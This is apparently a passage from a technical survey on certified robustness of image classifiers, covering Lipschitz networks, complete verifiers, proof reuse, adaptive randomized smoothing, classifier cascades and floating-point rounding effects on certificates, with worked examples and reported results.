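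The theorem establishes only that such a network exists. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find one, and that even if it does, the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant may be too loose to certify the inputs. The new classifier has to agree with the old one only on S. At an unchecked input it can return a different label, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this label is correct. The new classifier is in effect a nearest-neighbour rule, which usually classifies photographs poorly.

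A network's design can also prevent it from achieving what the theorem allows. Zhang and colleagues study inputs made of n zeros and ones, with labels given by simple logical rules such as "all of them are 1". Any two different inputs are an L-infinity distance of 1 apart, and a nearest-neighbour construction certifies all of them at radius 1/2. But for each such rule there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2n). A standard network here has linear layers with bounded weights, followed by functions that act on one coordinate at a time. For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006. Networks that sort values or compute L-infinity distances inside their layers can avoid this limit.

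### The price in accuracy

Certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so if two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their certified radii add up to at most D, and a large radius for one leaves less for the other. Training for large radii also tends to lower ordinary accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe a common training objective with a setting that raises certified accuracy at large radii but causes more mistakes on unaltered images.

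Leino and colleagues' 2021 results show how large the effect is. All figures are percentages of test images, and the radii are L2 distances.

| Images | Radius | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the Lipschitz network | Certified accuracy of the Lipschitz network | Certified accuracy of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
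| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 16.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network lost almost nine points of ordinary accuracy, and about a quarter of the images it labeled correctly had no certificate at radius 0.14. One forward pass gives every new input a certificate, but its radius will often be smaller than the application needs. The smoothing figures aren't quite equivalent to the others because they are probabilistic.

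Lipschitz networks have improved since then, mostly by getting larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and that making them larger soon stopped helping. Their network keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training and mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values sideways, which preserves distances. Accuracy was still rising with size in versions with one to two billion parameters. They report higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing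 as the two leading approaches for L2 distance.

More training data also raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points. If that trend continued, another 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

Some architectures have no finite Lipschitz constant. The standard attention layers in transformers, the design behind most current language models, multiply parts of the input by one another, so their output can change arbitrarily fast when the input is large. Attention layers with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

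## Why a complete verifier must be run again at a new input

A complete verifier can often prove a far larger radius than a Lipschitz formula gives. But most of its proof holds only for the ball it checked, so verifying a new input requires redoing most of the work.

A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show why. Its input is a single number t, and

f(t) = 1 − 100 · ReLU(t − 1.04)

is class A's score minus class B's, so the label is A when f(t) is positive. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The value of f is therefore 1 for every t up to 1.04. After that it falls steeply and crosses zero at t = 1.05, so the exact radius at t = 0 is 1.05.

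### How a complete verifier proves robustness

MIPVerify, published in 2019, is a typical complete verifier. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes how it turns the question of robustness into a list of constraints that any counterexample must satisfy.

For an image x and an L-infinity radius ε, the first constraints describe the ball by requiring each pixel value to lie within ε of its value in x and between 0 and 1. The program then goes through the network layer by layer. Let p be the number that enters a ReLU unit and z the number that leaves it. The program solves two optimisation problems to find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on p over the whole ball.

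If l is at least 0, the unit is on throughout the ball and z = p. If u is at most 0, the unit is off throughout and z = 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the limits don't settle which state the unit is in. For each undecided unit the program adds a switch a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ p,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ p − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = p, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0, so the two cases together describe the unit exactly.

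The final constraint requires some rival class to score at least as high as the predicted one. A solver looks for an input and a setting of the switches that satisfy all the constraints. If it succeeds, the input is a counterexample. If it rules out every combination of switches, the network is robust on the ball. Each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations, so 20 of them give about a million. Solvers can often discard large groups of combinations at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

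In the one-neuron network, a query at t = 0 with radius 1 covers the interval from −1 to 1. The ReLU unit's input, t − 1.04, lies between −2.04 and −0.04. The unit is therefore off over the whole interval, so f equals 1 there and the proof needs no switch.

At t = 0.1, the same radius covers the interval from −0.9 to 1.1. Over this interval, t − 1.04 ranges from −1.94 to 0.06, so the unit can be off or on. When it is off, f is 1, so that case contains no counterexample. When it is on, t lies between 1.04 and 1.1, and f falls to −5 at the upper end. The verifier returns t = 1.1 as a counterexample, so radius 1 fails. Running the network at the two centres would not have revealed this difference, because f equals 1 at both.

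### Which parts of the proof hold only for the ball

The ball sets the limits on the pixels. The limits l and u on every neuron depend on these pixel limits, and so does the division of units into on, off and undecided. The constraints for undecided units use the numerical values of l and u. When the solver closes a case, it has shown only that no input in this ball produces a counterexample with that case's switch settings.

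Reusing these parts for a different ball can give a wrong answer. The proof at t = 0 replaced the ReLU unit with the constant 0. If a program kept that replacement for the ball around 0.1, it would conclude that f equals 1 up to t = 1.1 and certify a ball that contains a counterexample. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that cuts, the extra constraints a solver derives to shorten its search, can similarly become invalid when the set of permitted inputs grows.

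All these parts stay valid for a ball inside the old one.

One kind of statement in the proof can also apply to inputs outside the ball. Suppose the verifier has shown that every list of neuron values in some set S at layer k leads to class A. This result depends only on the layers after k, so it holds for any input that produces values in S, however far that input is from the original. Several of the attempts to save work rely on such statements.

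### Does a complete certificate transfer?

A complete verifier's certificate at one input also certifies a smaller radius at other inputs inside the ball. The certificate at t = 0 has radius 1, so a radius of 0.9 is certified at t = 0.1 without running the verifier again. The exact radius there is only slightly larger, at 0.95.

A complete verifier must be run again to certify the original radius at a new centre, as the counterexample at t = 1.1 shows. It must also be run again for inputs outside the ball, such as 1.03, which the network labels A, and 1.06, which it labels B.

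The proof doesn't transfer either, because each new query is another instance of an NP-complete problem. A certificate at one input needn't make the query at a close neighbour easy. NP-completeness alone doesn't establish this, because it concerns the worst case, but a small construction does. It starts with a two-class network g and a query about g that is hard to settle, with the inputs scaled so that the query has L-infinity radius 1. A larger network adds one input, s. For s up to 1, the larger network gives class A a fixed lead, whatever the other inputs are. Between s = 1 and s = 1.1 it phases in g, so that at s = 1.1 it returns g's label. A few extra ReLU units are enough for this. Certifying radius 1 at s = 0 is trivial, but moving the centre to s = 0.1 brings s = 1.1 into the ball, and the new query is exactly as hard as the one about g.

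Real test images are usually too far apart for the inherited radius to help. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L-infinity distance from each MNIST test image to its closest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, while the largest radius they verified was 0.1, so no certificate in their experiments implied anything about another test image.

Verifying each image separately is slow even for small networks. MIPVerify took about 27 hours to check 99 images of the digit 0 at radius 0.03 on a network with 5,704 ReLU units, or roughly 16 minutes per image.

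### More proved at one input, less known elsewhere

The Lipschitz certificate for the one-neuron network at t = 0 has a radius of only 1/100 = 0.01, because f changes by 100 per unit beyond t = 1.04, which makes the Lipschitz constant 100. The verifier proved a radius 100 times larger. But the Lipschitz constant also gives a radius at every other input, after one run of the network there.

| Input t | f(t) | Exact radius | Radius implied by the verifier's certificate at t = 0 | Lipschitz radius after running the network at t |
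|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.995 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 1 | 4.05 | none | 0.01 |
| 5 | −395 | 3.95 | none | 3.95 |

For every neighbour closer than 0.99 to the certified input, the verifier's certificate guarantees a larger radius than the Lipschitz constant does. The Lipschitz constant gives the larger radius only near the edge of the certified ball and beyond it. At t = 5, the radius from the Lipschitz constant is exact, because f is equally steep from there to the decision boundary.

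A complete verifier can prove much more than a Lipschitz bound about each input on a fixed list, if there is time to run it on all of them. When new inputs keep arriving far from any certified one, the small Lipschitz radius may be the only guarantee available in time.

The Lipschitz radius is small only because of how this network scores its inputs. If the score equaled the signed distance from the boundary, here 1.05 − t, the Lipschitz radius would equal the exact radius at every input. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to score inputs this way "signed distance classifiers."

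### Bisecting to the exact radius

A single "yes" from the verifier at radius 1 gives only a lower limit on the robust radius of a nearby input, but bisection also gives an upper limit. At t = 0, six more queries, starting at radius 2, show that the exact radius is between 1.03125 and 1.0625.

This restores the two-sided bound for neighbours: every input at distance 0.1 has an exact radius between about 0.93 and 1.16. (The true values are 0.95 at t = 0.1 and 1.15 at t = −0.1.)

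Counterexamples are also useful at other inputs. Suppose the query at radius 1.0625 returned t = 1.06, which has label B. That input is 0.96 away from t = 0.1, so it refutes radius 1 there without another query. It is 1.16 away from t = −0.1, so it doesn't refute radius 1 at that input. The two-sided bound doesn't settle whether radius 1 holds there either, because 1 lies inside the range from 0.93 to 1.16. Radius 1 does hold at t = −0.1, but proving it takes a new query.

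Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, observe that the standard method, which checks one radius after another, can't reuse earlier computation. Their program, GeoCert, finds the exact radius in a single search. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and within each region every unit stays on or off and the scores are linear. The search starts in the region that contains x and keeps a list of walls, sorted by distance from x. At each step it takes the nearest wall. If that wall is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius. Otherwise the program crosses into the next region and adds that region's walls to the list.

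The distance to the nearest wall on the list is always a valid certified radius, so a user can stop the search early and keep that radius. In the one-neuron network, GeoCert would first reach the wall at distance 1.04, which certifies a radius of 1.04, and then the decision boundary at 1.05. The regions depend only on the network, so they would be the same for a search from another input, but the distances and the order of the search would change. There can also be exponentially many regions to visit.

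### Reusing the later layers of a proof

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) reuses proofs through templates. A template sets a lower and an upper limit for each neuron at an intermediate layer k, and a verifier has already proved that every combination of values within those limits leads to the required label. For a new region of inputs, the program computes the limits through the first k layers only. If they fit inside the template, the proof is complete; otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers.

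In the one-neuron network, let layer k be the output z of the ReLU unit. The template "z lies between 0 and 0.009" is valid because f is at least 0.1 for every z in that range. On the ball of radius 1 around t = −3, z is 0, so the template certifies that ball even though it is far from the original one. On the ball of radius 1 around t = 0.045, z reaches 0.005, which also fits the template. Around t = 0.1, z reaches 0.06 on a ball of the same radius, so the template doesn't apply and the verifier has to continue.

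To make a template, Fischer and colleagues find the largest L-infinity ball around an image that they can verify. The verifier's limits on the neurons at layer k form a box, which they scale to the largest size they can still verify. They mostly use templates for many alterations of the same image, such as a patch that an attacker can place over any 2-by-2 block of pixels. The patch has 729 possible positions on an MNIST image, each with its own proof.

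The four pixels in a patch can take any value, so a patch region doesn't fit inside a small L-infinity ball at the input, but it often does deeper in the network. On one robustly trained MNIST network, the limits for an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contained those for 61% of sampled patches at the first layer and 83% at the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest this happens because limits become looser with depth and because a network tends to bring similar images closer together as it turns pixels into higher-level features.

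The saving is limited because each query still has to pass through the first k layers. If the network has L layers that take equal time, and a share ρ of the queries fit a template, then the speed-up is at most

1 / (1 − ρ · (L − k)/L).

With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and 80% of queries fitting the template, the estimated speedup is about 2.3 times. The real speedup is lower because making the templates and comparing the limits also take time.

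Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* when templates fail. A ReLU unit that is undecided in a query is also undecided in any template that contains the query, so a template that covers many queries includes all of their undecided units. When these units differ from query to query, the template becomes too loose for the verifier to prove.

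The study that introduced FastCert tested up to 750,000 queries per network, all alterations of ten images. In one of its two sets of queries, placing templates at fixed layers, as earlier work had done, made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on the others. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, no query fitted a template. FastCert first tries 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none if they won't save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed placement.

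Most of these results concern repeated queries about one image, which is easier than handling a new image. Fischer and colleagues report that sharing between different images is also possible. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, making templates for unseen images takes hours of preparation on several thousand training images, and the highest speed-up was a factor of 1.21. The method also relies on an incomplete verifier, which on one MNIST network proved 56 of 88 correctly labeled images robust at radius 0.1, while complete verification proved 69.

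### Following an input set that moves

In a video, each frame is close to the last, so a verifier might not have to start again at every frame. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, study a verifier that splits a set of inputs into parts and bounds the network's output on each. They propose several ways to save work when the set changes gradually.

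One way to reuse an existing proof is to combine it with a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the verifier has shown that the outputs for a set of inputs all stay at least a distance m from violating the requirement, and the network has Lipschitz constant L. If every input in a new set lies within m/L of the old set, the requirement holds on the new set too. The program has to measure how far the set has moved, but it doesn't have to bound the outputs again.

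In the one-neuron network, the proof at t = 0 shows that f equals 1 throughout the ball, so m is 1. The Lipschitz constant L is 100, so radius 1 also holds at every centre less than m/L = 0.01 away. At t = 0.005, the certificate alone implies a radius of only 0.995, but combined with the Lipschitz constant it implies the full radius of 1. At t = 0.1, the shift is ten times the 0.01 limit, so the verifier has to bound the outputs again.

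Wei and Liu also keep the verifier's earlier split into parts, which avoids searching for a good split again. They recompute the limits only for parts that now contain new inputs. Another option is to prove the requirement in advance for a slightly enlarged set. The program then only has to check that each later set lies inside the enlarged one.

They tested these methods on a small network that predicts a person's movement from three earlier velocities, with the permitted range of one velocity component changing by 0.001 at each of 100 time steps. Verification from scratch took 11.2 seconds on average. Reusing the split reduced this to 2.4 seconds, and adding the Lipschitz test reduced it to 1.4. Both methods together with enlarged sets took 0.95 seconds, but the proof then covered only about 97% of the input set. (The paper's headline figure of a 100-fold speed-up comes from a different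 problem, in which the inputs stay fixed and the last layer of the network changes.)

In a second test, an image became darker by 1/256 at each step, and the classifier had to keep its label within an L-infinity distance of 2/256. The verifier found violations, so the Lipschitz test and the enlarged sets had no complete earlier proof to build on. Only the reuse of the split could be measured, and it reduced the average time from 64 to 37 seconds.

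### Adding inputs to a region that is already verified

Cheng and Yan consider a region of permitted inputs that grows when the system receives inputs outside it. The old proof has a set of neuron values for each layer. The network maps each set into the next, and the last set lies inside the safe range. If the first two layers map every input in the larger region into the old set at layer 2, the rest of the proof still applies, so the program only has to analyse those two layers.

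This can work because the old sets are usually larger than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and a quick calculation gives a neuron in the second layer an upper limit of 12. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, the same calculation gives 12.4, which is above the 12 that the old proof allows. An exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still holds. If the check fails at layer 2, the program can build new sets layer by layer and look for a later layer where they fit inside the old ones. In the worst case they never fit, and the verifier has to analyse the whole network again.

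This was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car with a network that picks the next point to steer towards from a camera image. As the car drove round a track, some images produced neuron values outside the verified region, so the region was enlarged to include them. Across four cases, the new check took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time.

These are by far the largest savings among the methods here, but the problem was much smaller. Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional ones, because the tools of the time couldn't handle the full network. The region was a box of neuron values partway through the network, so the result doesn't certify a ball of camera images. They also required the steering output to stay within a safe range, rather than a label to stay constant.

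### Verifying similar balls together

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's program, BaVerLy, verifies several balls in one search and remains complete. It bounds each ball separately up to an intermediate layer. From there, a single set of constraints covers all the balls, with an on/off variable for each. Exactly one of these variables must be on, so any solution shows which ball it came from.

If the solver finds no solution, every ball in the batch is robust. If it finds one, the solution may not be a real counterexample, because the limits at the intermediate layer can include neuron values that no input in the ball produces. BaVerLy therefore removes that ball from the batch and verifies it separately through the whole network, reusing the limits it has already computed. It then continues the search with the remaining balls.

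The batches need to contain images that the network processes in a similar way. BaVerLy runs the network once on every image, records which ReLU units are on, and groups images whose on/off patterns differ in few units. If a unit is on for one image and off for another, it becomes undecided when their balls are combined, which makes the search harder.

Joining the balls at the input layer instead works very badly, because the smallest box that contains several images also contains a huge number of images outside all of their balls. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tried this on 100 images of the digit 0, they proved at most two balls robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy settled all the correctly labeled images in 1.4 hours.

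BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify on each ball, over sets of 100 images of the same class. It was fastest relative to MIPVerify on images of the digit 1, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.8, a factor of 4.1. BaVerLy was faster per image on larger sets because they contain more images that are similar to one another.

BaVerLy needs the images before it starts. An image that arrives later still needs its own bounds computed through the early layers, and must then be verified in a new batch or separately. Designers often estimate a network's general robustness from the share of robust balls in a test set, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that this gives no guarantee for a ball outside the set.

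## Systems whose guarantee fails inside the certified ball

The containment proof used one symbol, f, for the classifier at x, at the neighbour y and at every input around y. It therefore implicitly assumes that the same function labels all these inputs and that the certifier analysed that function.

Some systems break this assumption by adjusting themselves to each input. Let k(x) be the setting that a system chooses for the input x, such as a noise level or one network out of several, and let f(x, k) be the label of x under setting k. The system's label is then

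S(x) = f(x, k(x)).

A certifier that runs at x keeps the setting k(x) fixed and proves that the label is constant throughout B(x, r) under that setting. At a neighbour y, however, the system uses k(y). If k(y) differs from k(x), the proof doesn't cover the label that y receives, so the claim that the system's label is constant throughout the ball may be false.

### Smoothing with noise chosen for each input

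In randomized smoothing, a higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but causes more mistakes. In tests by Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), the accuracy of smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% at σ = 0.12 to 67% at σ = 0.50. Inputs far from the decision boundary tolerate more noise than inputs close to it, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each input. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for the σ that gives each input the largest radius in the smoothing formula. They acknowledge that this radius is not a valid certificate by itself, because the system chooses a new σ at every neighbouring input.

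Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample with two-dimensional inputs. The base classifier returns label 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0) and label 0 everywhere else. At (50, 0), noisy copies almost never land in the disc, so adding more noise keeps increasing the certified radius. With σ = 20, about one copy in 18,000 lands there, and the formula gives a radius of about 77. At (0, 0), a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to smaller values, which keep nearly every noisy copy inside the disc, and the system returns label 1. The certified ball around (50, 0) therefore contains a point with a different label, (0, 0), which is 50 away.

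The smoothing formula is correct here. The certificate fails because the system uses different noise at (0, 0). If the system also used σ = 20 there, only about one noisy copy in 800 would land in the disc, and the label would be 0, as the certificate requires.

That example is extreme, but for images a much smaller difference in noise is enough to invalidate the proof. The length of a Gaussian noise vector with many coordinates is almost constant. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the length is about 55σ and typically varies by only 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the vector by about 2.8σ, or four times the typical variation. A base classifier could therefore return a different label for each noise level. Few real networks would behave this way, but the smoothing proof has to hold for every possible base classifier.

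Súkeník and colleagues calculate how similar the noise levels have to be. Suppose the top label has probability 0.999 at a CIFAR-10 image. With σ fixed at 0.5, the certified radius would be about 1.5. If σ instead varies, and its value at a neighbour is less than 95.3% of its value at the image, their method can't guarantee the neighbour's label, however close the neighbour is. For the larger images of ImageNet, the limit is 99.4%.

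They therefore let the noise vary very slowly, by about 1% or 2% per unit of L2 distance in their main experiments. At each distance, their certificate allows for the most extreme noise that this limit permits. It covers the whole system, including its choice of noise, so neighbours inherit radii in the usual way. Certified accuracy was modestly higher than with fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower at 0.50, and numerical problems prevented the method from working on ImageNet.

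### Storing earlier certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues repair their method by storing every input the program has labeled, along with its label and certified ball. The program computes a label and a ball for each new input and compares them with the stored ones. If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different label, the program gives it the stored label and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside a stored ball with a different label but the two balls overlap, the program shrinks the new ball until they no longer do.

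This prevents contradictions, but the labels depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the disc example, if (50, 0) arrives first, the system stores a ball of radius 77 with label 0, so (0, 0) later receives label 0 even though nearly all of its noisy copies have label 1. If (0, 0) arrives first, it receives label 1 with a radius of about 0.9, and the certificate at (50, 0) then shrinks to a radius of about 49.1.

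Súkeník and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit this by manipulating the order of the inputs. The guarantee also holds only while the system keeps its memory. A face-recognition camera that restarts loses its stored balls, and two phones with the same classifier but separate memories can disagree about an input that one of them has certified.

They also argue that the memory makes the smoothing formula almost irrelevant. The program could assign radii by another rule and still prevent contradictions by adjusting later labels. They estimate that it could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without overlaps, because the images are so far apart. Alfarra and colleagues report that differently labeled inputs never had overlapping balls in their experiments, but with test images this far apart, that is weak evidence that the radii would hold for close neighbours.

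### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove a condition under which noise chosen per input gives a valid certificate without any memory. Suppose the system chooses the same noise level throughout B(x, R₁), and the smoothing formula at x gives the radius R₂. Then the system's label is constant at every distance below

min(R₁, R₂).

Within that distance every input gets the same noise, so the system acts as a classifier with one fixed σ, and the ordinary smoothing proof applies. The noise can vary in any way outside the ball. This is consistent with the strict limits that Súkeník and colleagues found, because those limits concern neighbours that get different noise, and this certificate ends before the noise can change.

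The remaining problem is to prove that the choice of noise is constant. Sun and colleagues treat this choice as a separate classification task. A second smoothed classifier, with fixed noise, picks σ from a short list, and an ordinary smoothing certificate for that classifier gives R₁.

For example, let R₁ = 0.6 and R₂ = 0.9. The system has a certified radius of 0.6, which implies a radius of 0.4 for a neighbour at distance 0.2. The certificate implies no radius for a neighbour at distance 0.7, even though 0.7 is less than R₂, because the system may use different noise there.

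The chance that at least one of the two certificates is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. If each has a 0.0005 chance of error, both hold with probability at least 0.999.

The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation for each input, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than that of earlier methods with input-dependent noise. The relative gains were 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

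### Cascades that use the first successful certificate

A cascade runs several networks in a fixed order, each with its own certifier for the same radius ε, to certify more inputs than any single network can. It returns the label of the first network whose certifier succeeds on the input, and it uses that network's certificate as its own. If every certifier fails, it returns the last network's label without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every certifier in it is sound.

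The counterexample needs only two networks. At x, the first network can't certify its label, but the second certifies label A, so the cascade returns A as certified. At a neighbour x′ within ε, the first network certifies label B, so the cascade returns B without using the second network. The second network still gives x′ the label A, as its certificate at x guarantees.

This can happen with very simple classifiers. Consider two networks that take a single number t as input, and let ε = 1. The first changes its label from A to B at t = −0.5, and the second does so at t = 1.2. Each has a certifier that succeeds whenever that network's label is constant within distance 1 of the input.

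| Input t | First network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, not certified | A, certified | A, certified |
| 0.3 | B, not certified | A, not certified | A, not certified |
| 0.8 | B, certified | A, not certified | B, certified |

The cascade outputs a radius of 1 at t = 0, but its label changes at t = 0.5, where the first network starts to certify B. If that radius were correct, the label would also stay the same within 0.7 of t = 0.3, but it changes only 0.2 away.

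Each network's certificate is true of that network. The cascade's guarantee fails because its setting k(x), the choice of network, may change at a neighbouring input, and neither certificate rules that out.

### How often cascades fail in practice

Mangal and colleagues searched for such label changes in 15 cascades of two to seven networks each, all trained by other researchers. The table shows five of them, with all figures in percent. "Claimed" is the share of test images that the cascade labeled correctly and claimed to certify. "Refuted" is the share of those claims for which the search found a different label inside the ball. "Accuracy after the search" is the share of all test images that the cascade labeled correctly and for which the search found no label change.

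| Images | Distance and radius | Certified accuracy of the best single network | Claimed by the cascade | Refuted | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 85.27 | 9.65 |
| MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 51.95 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
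| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

The highest share of refuted claims in any cascade was 88.87%. In the first row, the cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 96.33% (the paper's abstract gives 97%), but its accuracy after the search was only 11.17%. Its best single network had a valid certificate and the right label for 95.54% of the images. Compared with that network, the cascade raised claimed certified accuracy by less than one percentage point and lost most of the valid guarantee.

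The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the search refuted 10% to 18% of the claims for L-infinity distance and 3% to 4% for L2. Mangal and colleagues write that accuracy after the search was almost always below the certified accuracy of the best single network. Their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. Because the search can miss label changes, it doesn't establish whether the other eight are more robust than their best single network.

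### Why voting keeps the guarantee

Mangal and colleagues also describe a sound way to combine networks. Every network votes on every input with a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system returns the label with the largest total weight, and networks that can't certify the input vote too. It certifies a label A only if

weight certified for A > weight not certified + weight certified for B

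for every rival label B.

A network that certifies its label at x gives the same label throughout the ball, so its vote can't change there. The other networks' votes might change, but even if they all switch to A's strongest rival, the inequality ensures that A still wins.

Suppose five networks have equal weights. If three certify A, one certifies B and one can't certify its label, A keeps at least 0.6 of the weight and B can reach at most 0.4, so the system certifies A. If only two certify A, one certifies B and two can't certify their labels, B could reach 0.6, so the system issues no certificate, even if A has the most votes at x.

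Unlike in a cascade, the certificates don't affect the label, only whether the system reports a guarantee. The same function therefore labels x and its neighbours, so a neighbour at distance d is robust within a radius of ε − d.

Voting can also certify more images than any single network in the vote. Mangal and colleagues imagine three networks that are each accurate and certified on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two of the three succeed on each of 75 images, the vote is accurate and certified on all 75. But networks trained on real images rarely overlap this way, and Mangal and colleagues report that it was difficult to improve certified accuracy on realistic datasets by voting.

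### A neighbour can keep its label and still be refused

Some systems return a label only if they can certify the input at a required radius ε, and otherwise abstain. A certificate at x guarantees the label that the underlying classifier gives to a neighbour inside the certified ball, but the system may still abstain on that neighbour.

For example, suppose a system refuses any input whose certified radius is below 0.14, and x has a certified radius of 0.2. An input y at distance 0.1 from x has the same label, but the certificate at x guarantees y a radius of only 0.1, so the system may refuse y. The certificate covers the classifier's label but not the output the user sees, which can also be "refused".

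By the ε + d rule, the certificate at x would need a radius of 0.24 for y to inherit a radius of 0.14. Even then, the system accepts y only if the certifier can prove a radius of 0.14 at y. A Lipschitz certifier can, and so can a complete verifier with enough time, but other incomplete methods may fail.

The system could instead accept y because of the stored certificate at x. This wouldn't change the label, since the classifier stays the same, but whether the system accepts an input would depend on which inputs it had already processed.

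A system that refuses inputs it can't certify avoids returning labels without a guarantee, but something else must then handle those inputs. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, point out that this fallback usually costs more, may need a human operator, and may provide no answer. They show that an attacker who tampers with a network's training can make certification fail, and so trigger a refusal, when an input contains a chosen pattern. The network still appears normal during evaluation. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points, and the defences they tried had little or no effect.

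No certificate is false in this attack. The attacker can only prevent the system from certifying the altered input and returning its label.

### Rounding in the certified radius

Certificates usually describe a network that calculates with real numbers. The program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The certificate may therefore concern a slightly different function from the one that labels the input.

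Rounding can affect the certificate by making the computed radius too large or by changing the scores when the network runs.

Jin and colleagues searched for label changes just inside the radii that certifiers report. They succeeded in more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against linear classifiers for MNIST and up to 15% against an MNIST neural network. For these figures, they also measured the distance between inputs in floating-point arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that distance instead, the rates were lower but still above zero. Linear classifiers are especially vulnerable because their certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for rounding error.

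Some of these inputs fall inside the reported radius only at the thirteenth decimal place, which would rarely matter to a user. But the rounding errors ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the data and on how many operations the model performs. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore not a sound solution. Jin and colleagues still found violations in some cases after reducing the radius by 0.1.

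They propose interval arithmetic instead. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate result, and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. It then reports the lower bound on the radius.

### Rounding when the network runs

A certificate can fail even when its radius is calculated exactly, if the proof ignores rounding in the network itself. Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate the exact radius by far more than a rounding error, which might seem to protect them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it does, using a certifier that does its own calculations exactly, so any failure had to come from the network's rounding.

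Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images found none at the radii people use for these networks (0.141 to 0.3).

This changed when Murray altered the networks' weights to amplify the rounding errors, while leaving their accuracy almost the same. The real-number certifier couldn't detect the problem. At the standard radii, the search refuted 24 certificates (0.25% of those issued) on MNIST, 204 (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher. The practical risk appears small for ordinary networks, but someone who supplies the weights can make it much larger.

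A larger Lipschitz constant can't account for rounding errors. Rounding can make a score jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so the running program has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray's correction keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds separate bounds on the rounding errors.

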